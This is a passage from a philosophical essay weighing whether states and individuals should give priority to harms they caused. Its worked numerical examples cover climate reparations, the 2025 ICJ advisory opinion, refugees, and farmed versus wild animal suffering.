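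This is convincing when the money would otherwise go to the rich state's own motorists. It is less convincing when the state has a fixed aid budget, because a mistake in Orsa's favour would then leave less for Tamar's children, who are just as ill. A government could reasonably accept weak evidence of its own responsibility as a reason to enlarge the budget, and still use its best estimate of p when dividing it between Orsa and Tamar.

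### Emissions that a state has already released

With climate change, there is much less doubt that industrial states are contributing to the harm. On Unruh's account, a state that emitted greenhouse gases in the past therefore lets itself do harm if it doesn't act now. The harms she considers include a rise in infectious diseases.

Suppose the state released 5 per cent of all the emissions behind the warming. It can drain marshes where warming would spread malaria, which would protect 1,000 people from the disease. For the same money, it could provide mosquito nets for 1,200 people in a region where malaria has always been common and warming makes no difference. If we treat 5 per cent of the new malaria as the state's own doing, draining the marshes prevents 50 cases that it caused and 950 that other states caused. It should drain the marshes only if

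50k + 950 > 1,200

so k has to be above 5. Now suppose it could instead spend the money on closing its own coal-fired power stations, and that this too would prevent 1,000 cases. All of these would have come from its own emissions, so k need only be above 1.2. Closing the power stations also prevents a harm from starting, which strengthens the case for it. The priority therefore gives a state much stronger reason to cut its own emissions than to protect people from warming that everyone caused.

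These figures divide the special weight in proportion to the state's share, a method that seemed wrong for the three men who pushed a car over a cliff. If every case of malaria caused by warming counted fully as the state's doing, a k of 4 would be more than enough to justify draining the marshes.

Measures against warming can also cause harm. In another of Unruh's cases, we adopt green technology to prevent a rise in disease, although making it will eventually cause comparable disease. Shortly before the factories open, we wonder whether to stop. As in Two Buttons, both harms would be our own, so k doesn't determine whether we should. Unruh adds a version in which we can pass a law now that would prevent us from abandoning the technology later. Passing it would be sensible if we expected to abandon the technology for bad reasons, but it would also prevent us from correcting a mistake.

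### Who should pay for climate damage

Philosophers and governments often discuss dividing the cost of climate damage according to who caused the harm, who benefited from its cause and who can pay. These three principles match three of Miller's connections. Suppose three states will share the £100 million cost of protecting a coast. Norland industrialised early and is still rich. Carrow industrialised early but has become poor. Lisk has few factories and grew rich by lending to factories elsewhere.

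| State | Polluter pays | Beneficiary pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | £60m | £50m | £45m |
| Carrow | £30m | £10m | £5m |
| Lisk | £10m | £40m | £50m |

Making polluters pay fits the view that each agent is responsible first for the harm it causes, but it would take £30 million from Carrow, whose own people may be going hungry. Making beneficiaries pay would take less from Carrow, which has little wealth left from its coal, but someone would have to work out how much of Lisk's wealth comes from emissions. Dividing the bill by ability to pay avoids both problems, but the largest share would fall to the state with the lowest emissions.

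Like Miller's connections, these principles don't determine whether a state should prioritise the coast over other suffering. If Lisk could instead spend its £50 million on a hospital that would do as much good, it would have much less reason than Norland to prefer the coast.

### The opinion of the International Court of Justice

In March 2023, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate, and what follows if they fail to do it and cause significant harm. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025, and the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) sets out its answers in full. An advisory opinion isn't binding, and the Court declined to say whether any particular state was responsible for climate damage.

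The Court applied the duty to prevent harm to other states' environments to the climate, rejecting some participants' argument that it covers only direct harm across a border, such as a polluted river. It is a duty to take care, so a state that takes every measure within its power has not broken it, even if the harm still happens. But the Court called the required standard of care "stringent". A state may break the duty by granting licences to look for oil, subsidising fossil fuels or failing to regulate private companies, though releasing greenhouse gases is not in itself a breach.

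A state that breaches an obligation must still perform it, and must stop any continuing wrongful act, for example by repealing a law. If the state has caused damage, it must also repair it, which can mean rebuilding roads and restoring ecosystems, or paying compensation where restoration is impossible. Gardner's continuity thesis would explain why one breach can leave a state with all these duties, since the reasons for protecting the climate remain after the state has failed to protect it.

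For a state to owe reparation, there must be "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between its wrongful act and the damage. The Court rejected some participants' argument that nobody could ever show this for climate change because so many states contribute. It also refused to presume the link, as others wanted. It said that scientists can work out each state's total contribution, past and present, and that an injured state may make a claim against one polluter without suing all the others. Where the exact amount of damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a single overall sum.

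Even a state that has suffered no damage may demand that a polluter stop and make reparation to the victims, but it can't claim anything for itself. This fits Gardner's view that an injustice is everyone's business. The right to make this demand does not oblige the state to put those victims first in its own aid budget. The Court did not consider how a polluter should choose between repairing climate damage and preventing equal suffering from other causes.

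In deciding how much to expect of each state, the Court relied on a principle in the climate treaties called common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities. This principle takes account of both a state's past and present emissions and its wealth and technology. Participants had also asked the Court to consider the "polluter pays" principle, but the Court did not include it in its summary of the principles that guide the law.

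### Emissions from before 1990

Much of the warming comes from gas that people released before they understood what it would do. The Court cites an estimate that 58 per cent of all human emissions up to 2019 came before 1990, the year of the first report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. Suppose a state released 6 per cent of the emissions before 1990 and 2 per cent of those since. Its share of the total is

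0.58 × 6% + 0.42 × 2% = 4.32%

If the earlier emissions don't count because the state was ignorant, only the 0.84 per cent from after 1990 is left, and the state's share of the bill falls by about four-fifths.

The 1990 date is lenient to emitters, since the judges in *Lliuya v RWE* thought the harm was foreseeable by the mid-1960s. But even real ignorance may not remove the duty. A government that learned in 1990 that its past emissions would keep warming the planet for centuries was in much the same position as the woman who learned that she had put arsenic in the tea. Its ignorance excuses it for burning coal in 1950, but not for ignoring the consequences after 1990.

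The woman only has to drive back and warn somebody, while the government may have to spend billions. It might be unfair to ask as much of people who couldn't have known better as of people who could. But as with the poisoner's malice, that affects how much a state must spend in total more than whose suffering it should relieve first.

The Court's opinion doesn't settle this. It didn't decide when states' obligations began, leaving that to be determined case by case, and it considered only wrongful acts, not harm that states cause lawfully. A state that harmed other countries before it had a legal duty to prevent the harm might therefore owe them nothing under the rules the Court described, though it might still have a moral duty to help.

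### The loss and damage fund

Governments have also set up a fund for countries that climate change is already harming. According to the UN climate convention secretariat's web page *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, it is for particularly vulnerable developing countries. It covers economic losses and losses that are hard to put a price on, whether they come from sudden disasters or slow changes.

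The loss and damage fund has little money. Contributions are voluntary (Climate Funds Update, 2026). Governments initially pledged about $661 million at the 2023 climate conference in Dubai. By April 2025 they had promised almost $800 million but paid in only $321 million (Eco-Business, *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*). The board's report to UNFCCC (2025) describes a start-up phase of $250 million for 2025 and 2026. On 7 July 2026 the fund had $474 million available, about a sixth of the $2.8 billion that countries had requested (Palmuu, 2026, *Loss & Damage Fund*).

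The most recent climate conference ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026. Governments adopted decisions meant to strengthen the bodies that deal with loss and damage. But according to Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, developed and developing countries still disagree about how large and how predictable the support should be.

The Court found that states' contributions to the fund do not rest on legal responsibility. According to the United Nations text of its opinion, governments stated when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 that the agreement's article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. The Court added that the ordinary rules on legal responsibility still apply, so a country that receives money from the fund could still claim reparation from a polluter.

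The fund helps people who lost their homes in a climate-related flood, but not people who lost just as much in an earthquake. If contributions are a kind of repair, a large emitter has an obvious reason to put flood victims first, but then it is strange that the emitter decides how much to pay. If contributions are simply aid, it is hard to see why flood victims should come before earthquake victims. A donor might have practical reasons, such as expecting floods to become more common while other agencies deal with earthquakes. A country that has emitted almost nothing probably has only practical reasons to put flood victims first.

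### Refugees whom a state has displaced

Leila and Sofia live in the same refugee camp and are in equal danger. Leila fled when a foreign state bombed her town in an unjust war. Sofia fled a civil war in which that state had no part. The state can now take only one more refugee.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer bases the general duty to help refugees on a principle of mutual aid, under which people should help a stranger in urgent need if the burden and risk are fairly low. Leila and Sofia can both appeal to this principle. But in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer also argues that a state has stronger obligations, like those it has to its own nationals, to people it helped turn into refugees. He thinks the injury creates an affinity between them and the state, and gives the example of the Vietnamese who fled to the United States after the Vietnam War.

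Affinity seems the wrong explanation, because Leila may loathe the state that bombed her town, and it would owe her no less if she did. James Souter's account avoids this problem by treating asylum as reparation. According to a summary in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2020), he thinks Western states owe asylum to refugees whom they displaced by military intervention or by supporting repressive regimes. A state that supports a repressive regime may only enable the harm the regime does, so people who fled that regime might have a weaker claim than Leila's, though still a stronger one than Sofia's.

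Giving Leila priority breaks the tie in her favour. If Sofia has two children who are also in danger, and the place is a flat large enough for all three of them, the state should offer it to Leila only if k is above 3. Leila might prefer to go home. If the state can make her town safe again, rebuilding it could satisfy her claim and leave the flat for Sofia and her children.

### States that harm refugees on their way

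A state can also harm refugees it did nothing to displace. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Refugees*, from the same issue of the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, Bradley Hillier-Smith argues that philosophers have mostly treated Western states as innocent bystanders deciding whether to rescue refugees. He thinks this ignores how those states harm people who try to reach them.

Hillier-Smith's simplest example is border violence. He cites reports of police beating refugees in Calais and on Hungary's border with Serbia, and of guards in Hungary soaking them with water in freezing weather. He also discusses EU states' funding of detention centres in Libya, where refugees whom the authorities had sent back faced starvation, rape and torture. He argues that sending refugees back harms them even though other people commit the torture, just as pushing someone in front of a train harms them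 even if you didn't set the train moving. He says the same of shutting refugees into squalid and violent camps on the Greek islands.

Containment is harder to classify. Under agreements with Libya and Turkey, European states blocked the routes refugees could have used to escape poverty and abuse, but they didn't cause the poverty or put anyone in it. Hillier-Smith compares this with tying a stranger to a track as a train approaches, when she could otherwise have easily stepped aside. Tying her down seems just as bad as pushing her onto the track, and so does building a barrier around her. Woollard's account supports this verdict because you added the rope or barrier, and it forms part of the sequence leading to her death. Hillier-Smith concludes that containing refugees is like tying them to the track.

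The comparison is open to question, because the stranger would step onto ground that doesn't belong to you, while refugees want to enter the state's own territory. If a man is running from an attacker and you bolt your front door, you may be behaving terribly, but it's less clear that you harm him in the way his attacker does. This objection is stronger for a state that only closes its own border than for one that stops refugees abroad. Paying Libya to stop people before they reach Europe is more like paying a neighbour to hold the man in the street.

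Hillier-Smith also appeals to the rule against *refoulement*, which forbids states from returning refugees to places where their lives, freedom or human rights would be in danger. He compares breaking this rule to throwing a child back into deep water after she has climbed onto your land, and containment to holding her at arm's length in the water so that she can't climb out. He argues that if the first is unthinkable, the second should be too, and that international law should forbid both.

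Serena Parekh, by contrast, thinks refugees often spend years in camps as an unintended result of many states pursuing aims that are acceptable in themselves. On her view, these states share a responsibility to change the system, much as Young's shoppers do. Hillier-Smith agrees that such structural injustices exist, but thinks specific policies like the Libyan one are direct wrongs that the states responsible must end and put right.

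Ending these harms doesn't usually compete with helping anyone else. A government can stop its police from beating people without taking money from a clinic, and it may even save some. An impartialist would agree that it should. The size of k matters only afterwards, when the government has to choose between, for example, treating a man who caught tuberculosis in a detention centre it paid for and treating someone equally ill from a prison it had no part in.

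### Whether the priority is unfair to other refugees

Suppose a state has room for 5,000 refugees. Ten thousand people have fled a war it started, and another ten thousand, in equal danger, have fled a war it had nothing to do with. Each needs one place. If k is 4, the state should give all 5,000 places to people from its own war and none to the others, because each person in the first group has a stronger claim than anyone in the second. The result is the same for any priority, however slight, even if k is 1.01 or the priority is only a tie-breaker.

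The state could hold a lottery that gives each person from its own war four times the chance of each of the others. People from its own war would then have a 40 per cent chance each and get about 4,000 places, while the others would have a 10 per cent chance each and get about 1,000. This seems fairer, but it is hard to reconcile with the broken glass case, where nobody who thinks you should warn Anna first would want you to roll a die to choose between her and Ben. Perhaps a lottery is more appropriate for immigration because a policy could exclude the same group year after year, while you choose between Anna and Ben only once.

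Alternatively, the state could admit its own victims in addition to the people it would have admitted anyway. Woollard thinks we must make greater sacrifices for those we endanger, and on that basis a state that started a war should admit more refugees than a bystander would. Its citizens would then bear the burden of its special duty, and other refugees would lose nothing. An impartialist would welcome the extra places but would still ask why they should go to people from one war when people from the other are in equal danger.

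Whether the priority leaves some refugees worse off also depends on what other states do. Imagine three states with places for 10,000 refugees each. Two have each displaced 10,000 people, and another 10,000 have fled a drought that no state caused. If the two states take their own victims and the third takes the people who fled the drought, everyone is safe. If the third state refuses, the 10,000 people left out are all those who fled the drought. If the other two states had instead drawn lots among all 30,000 refugees, each refugee would have had a two-in-three chance of a place.

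## Humans and other species: suffering from farms and suffering in nature

A hen with a broken bone in a crowded shed suffers because people bred her and put her there. A sparrow dying of an infection in a hedge may be in just as much pain, though usually no person caused it. People who give priority to preventing the harm we cause will want to address suffering on farms first. Impartialists will want to focus on wherever we can prevent more suffering, which might be in nature because there are so many wild animals.

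### How many animals there are

In Clearer Thinking's interview *Ambitious goals for reducing animal suffering (with Jeff Sebo)* (2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo estimates that people farm more than 100 billion vertebrates a year, mostly chickens and fish. That is close to the number of humans who have ever lived, which he puts at 110 to 120 billion. He also estimates that people farm over 400 billion shrimps and over a trillion insects a year, and that industrial fishing kills another one to three trillion animals. The figures are rough, partly because some industries record the weight of their animals rather than the number.

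These are yearly totals. Because a chicken reared for meat lives for only a few weeks, far fewer farmed animals are alive at any one time. Estimates for wild animals are usually of the number alive at once. Sebo's *Wild animal ethics* puts that number in the quintillions (a quintillion is a billion billion), compared with billions of humans and domesticated animals.

It is much less certain how many of these animals can suffer. In *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, Sandler and Palmer (2025) report general agreement that mammals and birds are sentient, and strong evidence that reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and octopuses are too. They say that claims about insects are contested. The total depends heavily on insects and other small invertebrates because they are so numerous.

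We also don't know how bad wild lives are. Many species have hundreds or thousands of young at a time, most of which die within days. Moen, in *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, thinks it likely that billions of wild animals have even more painful lives than captive animals. Other researchers doubt that wild lives are so bad, and an animal that dies within hours of hatching may not have suffered for long. Sebo writes that wild animals experience more than 99 per cent of all suffering, but this figure is no more certain than our guesses about what very small animals feel.

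### How large k would have to be

Suppose you can press only one of two buttons. One would end all suffering on farms, and the other would end all suffering in the wild. Suppose also that 100 billion farmed animals and one quintillion wild animals are alive, or ten million wild animals for every farmed one. Sebo assumes, for the sake of argument, that only 1 per cent of wild animals have any welfare, and that those animals have on average 1 per cent as much as humans and domesticated animals. We can apply similar discounts to suffering.

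| Wild animals that can suffer | How much each suffers, compared with a farmed animal | k needed to press the farm button |
|---|---|---|
| All | as much | above 10,000,000 |
| 1% | as much | above 100,000 |
| 1% | 1% as much | above 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.005% as much | above 5 |

Even with both of Sebo's discounts, k must be above 1,000 to justify pressing the farm button, far more than the poisoner cases could support. Someone whose k is 5 should press it only if a typical sentient wild animal suffers less than one twenty-thousandth as much as a farmed animal. That ratio isn't absurd if the typical animal is a midge, but the choice then depends on how much midges suffer.

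No one has buttons like these, and without them "equally preventable" can mean two things. If a million pounds would reduce both kinds of suffering by the same *percentage*, k has to be as high as in the table for farms to come first. But if each pound would prevent the same *amount* of suffering on farms as in the wild, any k above 1 puts farms first, however much wild suffering remains. This is because the size of a problem matters to a donor only if her money prevents more suffering when the problem is larger.

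At present, suffering from farms may be easier to reduce than suffering in nature. Sebo told Clearer Thinking that ending industrial farming is hard but that we know how to do it, by gradually replacing it with plant-based food. He and two colleagues have proposed a worldwide ban by 2050. With wild animals, we know little about what they need and lack both the means and the political will to provide it. *Animals and climate change* (2017) draws a similar contrast, finding it relatively clear how to address animal farming and "not at all clear" how to address the effects of climate change on wild animals.

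In a hypothetical case, £1,000 would spare 100 hens from a year in cages. Spent on research, the same £1,000 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a vaccine that spares 50,000 wild animals equal suffering. The research would spare 50 animals on average, so even an impartialist should help the hens. If the chance were 1 in 100, the research would spare 500 on average, and k would have to be above 5 to favour the hens. Two people who disagree about k may support the same farm campaign for now and disagree later, once biologists know more.

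### Leaving wild animals alone

Many people who object to factory farms don't think we have to help wild animals. The best-known basis for this view is the philosopher Tom Regan's theory of animal rights. In *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, Clare Palmer (2015) describes the theory as concerned with negative rights, such as the right not to be killed. Regan says we have no duty to stop predators. Palmer thinks a theory with only negative rights is incomplete, because it would not even require us to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond.

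Palmer (2011), in *Animal Ethics in Context*, argues that whether we must help wild animals caught in floods after a storm depends on the context, including our history with them. She calls this the contextual view. Like Kamm, she thinks that when we harm an animal we take away something it would have had without us, whereas if we don't help, it is no worse off than if we had never existed. She concludes that we have no general duty to help. But we owe special help to animals we have harmed and to those we have deliberately made dependent on us, much as parents owe special care to a child they brought into the world. In her view, a farmer must therefore dig her sheep out of a snowdrift, though nobody has to do the same for a deer.

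Palmer thinks we may still help the deer if we want to. Some people hold the stricter view that we should leave nature alone even when we could relieve suffering. *Palmer, Chap 4*, a set of lecture notes on her book, calls this the strong form of the "laissez-faire intuition". The weak form forbids only harm. The notes also describe a "no-contact" form, on which we may have duties to animals whose lives overlap with ours.

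Palmer's contextual view goes further than giving priority to the harms we cause. Someone who gives priority to the harms she causes has a reason to help both the sheep and the deer, and a stronger reason to help the sheep. On Palmer's view, the farmer would have no duty to leave her sheep to help the deer, however many there were, or even to dig the deer out afterwards when she had nothing else to do.

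### Helping whatever the cause

Faria (2015), in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*, replies that an individual's interest in avoiding a harm is equally strong whatever causes it. A leg injury is just as bad for someone whether it comes from a falling tree or an attacker. But Palmer, like those who favour Anna, can accept this and still hold that whoever caused the harm has a further reason to help.

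Faria's objection to the comparison with parents is stronger. Even if parents have more reason to help their own children, they may still have a duty to save a stranger's child from malaria when they easily can. Likewise, a special duty to the sheep doesn't show that we have no duty to the deer. Faria argues that Palmer's reasoning supports at most a weaker view, on which our reasons to help animals are stronger when we made them vulnerable. This view is close to the priority of own harms with a finite k.

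To test the stronger view, Faria imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. Button A makes all humans immune to lethal cancers, and button B does this only for people with whom we have morally relevant connections. Palmer's view seems to imply that we must press B but needn't press A, which most people would find odd. The case is good evidence that we have some duty to people we have no connection with. It doesn't count against giving priority to those we do, because A helps everyone whom B would help. To test that priority, we would need one button that saves a million connected people and another that saves two million different people.

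Palmer does think we must help distant humans, because societies are connected in ways that benefit some people and harm others. Faria answers that people don't cause earthquakes, and that some humans can't take part in trade, politics or even communication. If we must help people in these cases too, the duty can't depend on such connections, and Faria sees no good reason to exclude animals from it.

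To explain this side of the debate, Sandler and Palmer describe a hiker who comes across a tortoise that has flipped over and will die without help. If she would have to help an injured stranger, it seems she should turn the tortoise over, which would demand less of her. One doesn't have to be a consequentialist to accept this. Kyle Johannsen, for example, argues for a collective duty to help wild animals, possibly by vaccinating them and using gene editing to spread beneficial traits. Oscar Horta supports vaccination, fertility control and rescue after extreme weather. Jeff McMahan has discussed changing predators genetically so that they no longer hunt.

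Brian Tomasik argues, according to a summary of his essay that Babel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that animal advocates should consider shifting their attention to wild animals because there are vastly more of them than captive animals. He thinks activists should first persuade others to care about wild animals, so that people with more advanced technology will reduce the animals' suffering rather than multiply it. He doesn't recommend redesigning ecosystems now.

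Sandler and Palmer also report several objections. Helping one animal often harms another that it eats or competes with. The philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves argue that we have no reason to expect intervention in ecosystems to reduce suffering rather than increase it. And if most wild lives are bad and we can't improve them, the great loss of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years would seem to have been good, which many people find absurd. These are serious objections to particular projects, and perhaps to caring only about welfare. But they give little support to the view that the harms we cause take priority, because the effects of saving animals from harms that people caused are just as hard to predict.

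### Where Sebo expects agreement

Sebo thinks that consequentialists and their opponents should support much the same policies for wild animals. He argues from both directions.

1. In theory, consequentialists should reduce wild suffering by any means, including killing predators or paving over habitats. In practice, such measures could have disastrous side effects and make people less compassionate, so consequentialists should mostly prefer cautious, non-invasive help.
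2. In theory, rights theorists should leave wild animals alone. But most of them think that if you push someone into a pond, even by accident, you must rescue her. As people destroy forests and warm the climate, more and more wild animals are in the position of the person in the pond.
3. Both sides can therefore support reducing the wild suffering that people cause, if they can do so respectfully and effectively.

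The first step gives consequentialists a reason to be cautious, but no reason to prioritize preventing harms that people caused. Sebo's examples include safer windows and animal crossings over roads, but also vaccination against diseases that can spread to humans, and people may not have caused those diseases. The two sides agree about which projects are worth doing, but they may still choose differently if there is only enough money for one.

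Palmer's *Climate Change and Wild Animals* gives one example where the two sides agree and one where they disagree. In Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, the shallow lagoons where endangered tapirs drink are drying out, partly because of climate change. A conservation charity has proposed artificial waterholes. Both sides can support these because they would relieve thirst and help put right an injustice, though a consequentialist would first check whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

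Polar bears are a harder case. As autumn ice forms later, they may starve unless people feed them. Someone who thinks we owe them help because we melted the ice has a reason to feed them. A consequentialist also has to count the seals that the bears will kill if they survive, and may decide to let the bears starve. If it matters that we caused the bears' hunger but the seals' suffering doesn't matter, then k affects the decision, and the two sides have not converged.

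### Whether any harm is still natural

Sebo also suggests that perhaps no harm is fully natural now that human activity affects everything. Even hunger, disease and predation might be "at least partly human-caused". If so, it might seem that people who give priority to preventing the harms they cause should devote themselves to helping wild animals.

But if all animal suffering counts as fully ours, the priority no longer helps us choose which animals to help. Suppose k is 4. A unit of the hen's suffering and a unit of the sparrow's would each count as four, so we should help whichever animal would benefit more, just as if k were 1. However, the amount we have to do would change. On Woollard's view, we must make greater sacrifices for those we put at risk, so people might owe wild animals much more money and effort than bystanders would. Palmer similarly says that if climate change does give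 us obligations to most sentient animals, this makes the contextual view more demanding but doesn't refute it.

Sebo says only that harms may be *partly* human-caused. The priority can still rank harms if the share that people caused varies between them. We can reuse the formula for a state that may have caused an illness, replacing the probability with this share, s, so each unit of suffering has a weight of 1 + s(k − 1). The shares here are invented.

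| Animal | Share that people caused | Weight when k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hen in a cage | 100% | 4 |
| Koala burned in a fire that warming made worse | 20% | 1.6 |
| Sparrow with an infection | 1% | 1.03 |

The share for the sparrow might even be zero. People have influenced nearly every wild animal's life, but influencing a life is different from contributing to a particular harm. Warmer weather may change which gazelle a lion catches without making gazelles in general more likely to die, just as a trip to the supermarket may change who has an accident. Unruh's reply applies here too, because as far as anyone could tell, nobody has raised any gazelle's risk. Climate change also helps some animals, such as the armadillos Palmer mentions, which are spreading north into Illinois.

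Palmer also thinks climate change creates weaker obligations than breeding dependent animals does, because its effects on animals are less intentional, less predictable and harder to identify. She expected the argument about prediction to weaken over time, and scientists can now forecast some of these effects well enough for governments to plan for them, as with the polar bears. A lack of intention doesn't seem to remove the obligation either, since you have one to Anna even though you didn't mean to drop the bottle in her path.

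### A window and a parasite

Two thrushes in a park each spend an hour dying in equal pain. One has flown into the glass wall of an office block, and the other has a parasite that people did nothing to spread. An impartialist would give equal priority to preventing each death. On the contextual view, only the first thrush could have a claim to human help.

The owner of the office block is in much the same position as the person who dropped the bottle. The owner put up the glass, meant no harm, and can still do something before the next bird arrives. Suppose £2,000 would pay either for patterned film that birds can see, which would spare 20 birds from hitting the glass, or for a treatment that would spare 60 birds from the parasite. The owner should buy the film if k is above 3. A bird charity that has never put up a building has no such reason to favour the film, and should pay for the treatment.

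On the debt view, you also owe the film to the birds. A bird can't demand the film or know whose window it hit, but we can owe things to babies, who can't make demands either. Lewinsohn's case of the endangered building also suggests that you can wrong someone without knowing who she will be. But unlike the tea drinker, who could tell the poisoner to save the drowning strangers first, a bird can't release you from the debt by telling you to spend the money on fighting the parasite instead.

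Sebo also wants to begin with windows, and he describes safer glass as a way to "reduce and repair" harms that people impose on animals. But most of the reasons he gave Clearer Thinking for starting there don't depend on who caused the harm. The changes are small and reversible, researchers can monitor the results, and the public finds the idea easy to accept. An impartialist could accept all these reasons, and would switch to treating the parasite if a cheap and safe treatment became available.

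It may eventually be possible to prevent the suffering that some parasites cause. Sandler and Palmer mention a proposal to eradicate the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. If an agency could prevent far more pain by eradicating screwworms than by replacing glass, it would need a very high k to justify replacing the glass first. It would have no reason to apply k at all unless it was responsible for the buildings.

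### Whether humanity is the agent

Considering only the harm she has caused, someone who has never eaten animal products seems to have no more reason to help caged hens than wild sparrows. But campaigners often say that *we* inflict this suffering on farmed animals. If "we" means humanity, and humanity is an agent, then perhaps even a lifelong vegan shares a duty to help the hens first.

Humanity meets Unruh's two conditions for letting oneself do harm better than one might expect. It persists over time, and its actions make an enormous difference to animals. But like Millennials, it has no budget and no way of making decisions together. Governments could partly change this by agreeing to the ban that Sebo and his colleagues propose. The states in the agreement could then decide together how to carry it out, and they would be the agent.

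Palmer admits that it is too casual to say that "humans" are responsible for climate change, because some are much more responsible than others and many are its victims. She thinks this matters less for wild animals, since wildlife agencies and charities would provide most of the help. But this doesn't settle which animals they should help first. An agency has a special reason to begin with animals harmed by climate change only if it acts for the people who caused the warming, for example because a tax on their fuel funds its work.

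It can also be unclear which people are responsible. Palmer asks who should help a sick feral cat several generations after somebody abandoned its ancestor. The person who abandoned the ancestor may be dead, and it seems unfair to blame the people who happen to live nearby. Holding humanity as a whole responsible avoids the question, but leaves no particular person with a duty to help the cat.

Treating humanity as the agent also removes the distinction between what you did and what other people did. Suppose a stranger, rather than the wind, had dropped the bottle in Ben's path. If humanity is the agent, it dropped both bottles, and you have no more reason to warn Anna than to warn Ben. Those who think you should still warn Anna rather than Ben must count you as an agent in your own right. They could also give some extra weight to what humanity does, so that even to a vegan the hens would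 count for slightly more than the sparrow. But a vegan who feels that people's treatment of hens is especially urgent may simply be outraged by it, as the Dutch respondents were by drilling that threatened seals, without thinking of it as her own doing.

Most people have a reason to reduce farm suffering that does not depend on what humanity as a whole causes. Someone who buys eggs probably contributes a little to the suffering of hens, just as someone who buys a shirt contributes a little to pollution from the dye works. The companies that run the sheds and the governments that subsidise them contribute much more. Each buyer, company and government has a reason to end its own contribution first, though this is a tiny fraction of the total for all but the largest companies and governments.

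### Animals that cause suffering

Animals also cause a great deal of suffering. A lion would have a special reason to spare a zebra if it were responsible for its kills, but Regan and most other philosophers deny that lions are moral agents. On their view, a zebra in a lion's jaws is in the same position as Ben, because nobody is responsible for the danger.

The evidence about other animals is less clear. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) discusses a dog in Chile that ran through traffic to drag an injured dog off a busy road. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks such animals act for moral reasons, because their emotions respond to another animal's distress. But he denies that they are morally responsible, since they can't reflect on their motives. Delon doubts that one can easily hold both views, because people often act from habit or emotion without reflecting, and we still hold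 them responsible. He concludes that animals are either less moral or more responsible than many philosophers think.

Delon also warns that overestimating animals' moral abilities is risky. He cites experiments in which people gave less moral standing to animals they saw as harmful, and he worries that people who thought of wolves or coyotes as immoral would treat them worse.

An animal can give priority to its own victims only if it recognises that it caused the harm and treats this as a reason to help. The dog in Chile responded to distress, and presumably would have done so whoever had caused it. A chimpanzee that comforts a companion it has just bitten may come closer to giving such priority, though it might only want to restore the friendship.

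Even if lions were responsible for their kills, this would make little difference to our reasons to intervene. Steuwer's reasoning about the villain's trolley implies that a bystander would have no more reason to save a zebra from a guilty lion than from an innocent one.

A predator's kills matter more if a person put the predator there. In *Human Responsibility for Predation*, Palmer (2023) examines Josh Milburn's view that humans can become responsible for an animal's kills. The criteria she finds in his work include whether a person raised the risk to the prey, could foresee this, intended the kills, or had a special responsibility for the predator. Palmer objects that, as Milburn applies these criteria, they would rule out most wildlife rehabilitation, reintroduction and rewilding. For example, a rescuer who healed and released an owl would be responsible for the mice it later ate.

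A cat that hunts tits is a clearer case. According to the lecture notes *Palmer, Ch 8*, the cat's owner is at least loosely responsible for where it is, and she benefits from having a cat while the tits are harmed. She therefore has a special reason to keep it indoors, or at least to put a bell on its collar. Suppose a bell would save five tits this winter, and the same money spent on food would save ten from starving. If being eaten and starving are equally bad for a tit, the owner should buy the bell only if k is above 2, while a neighbour without a cat should buy the food whatever k is.
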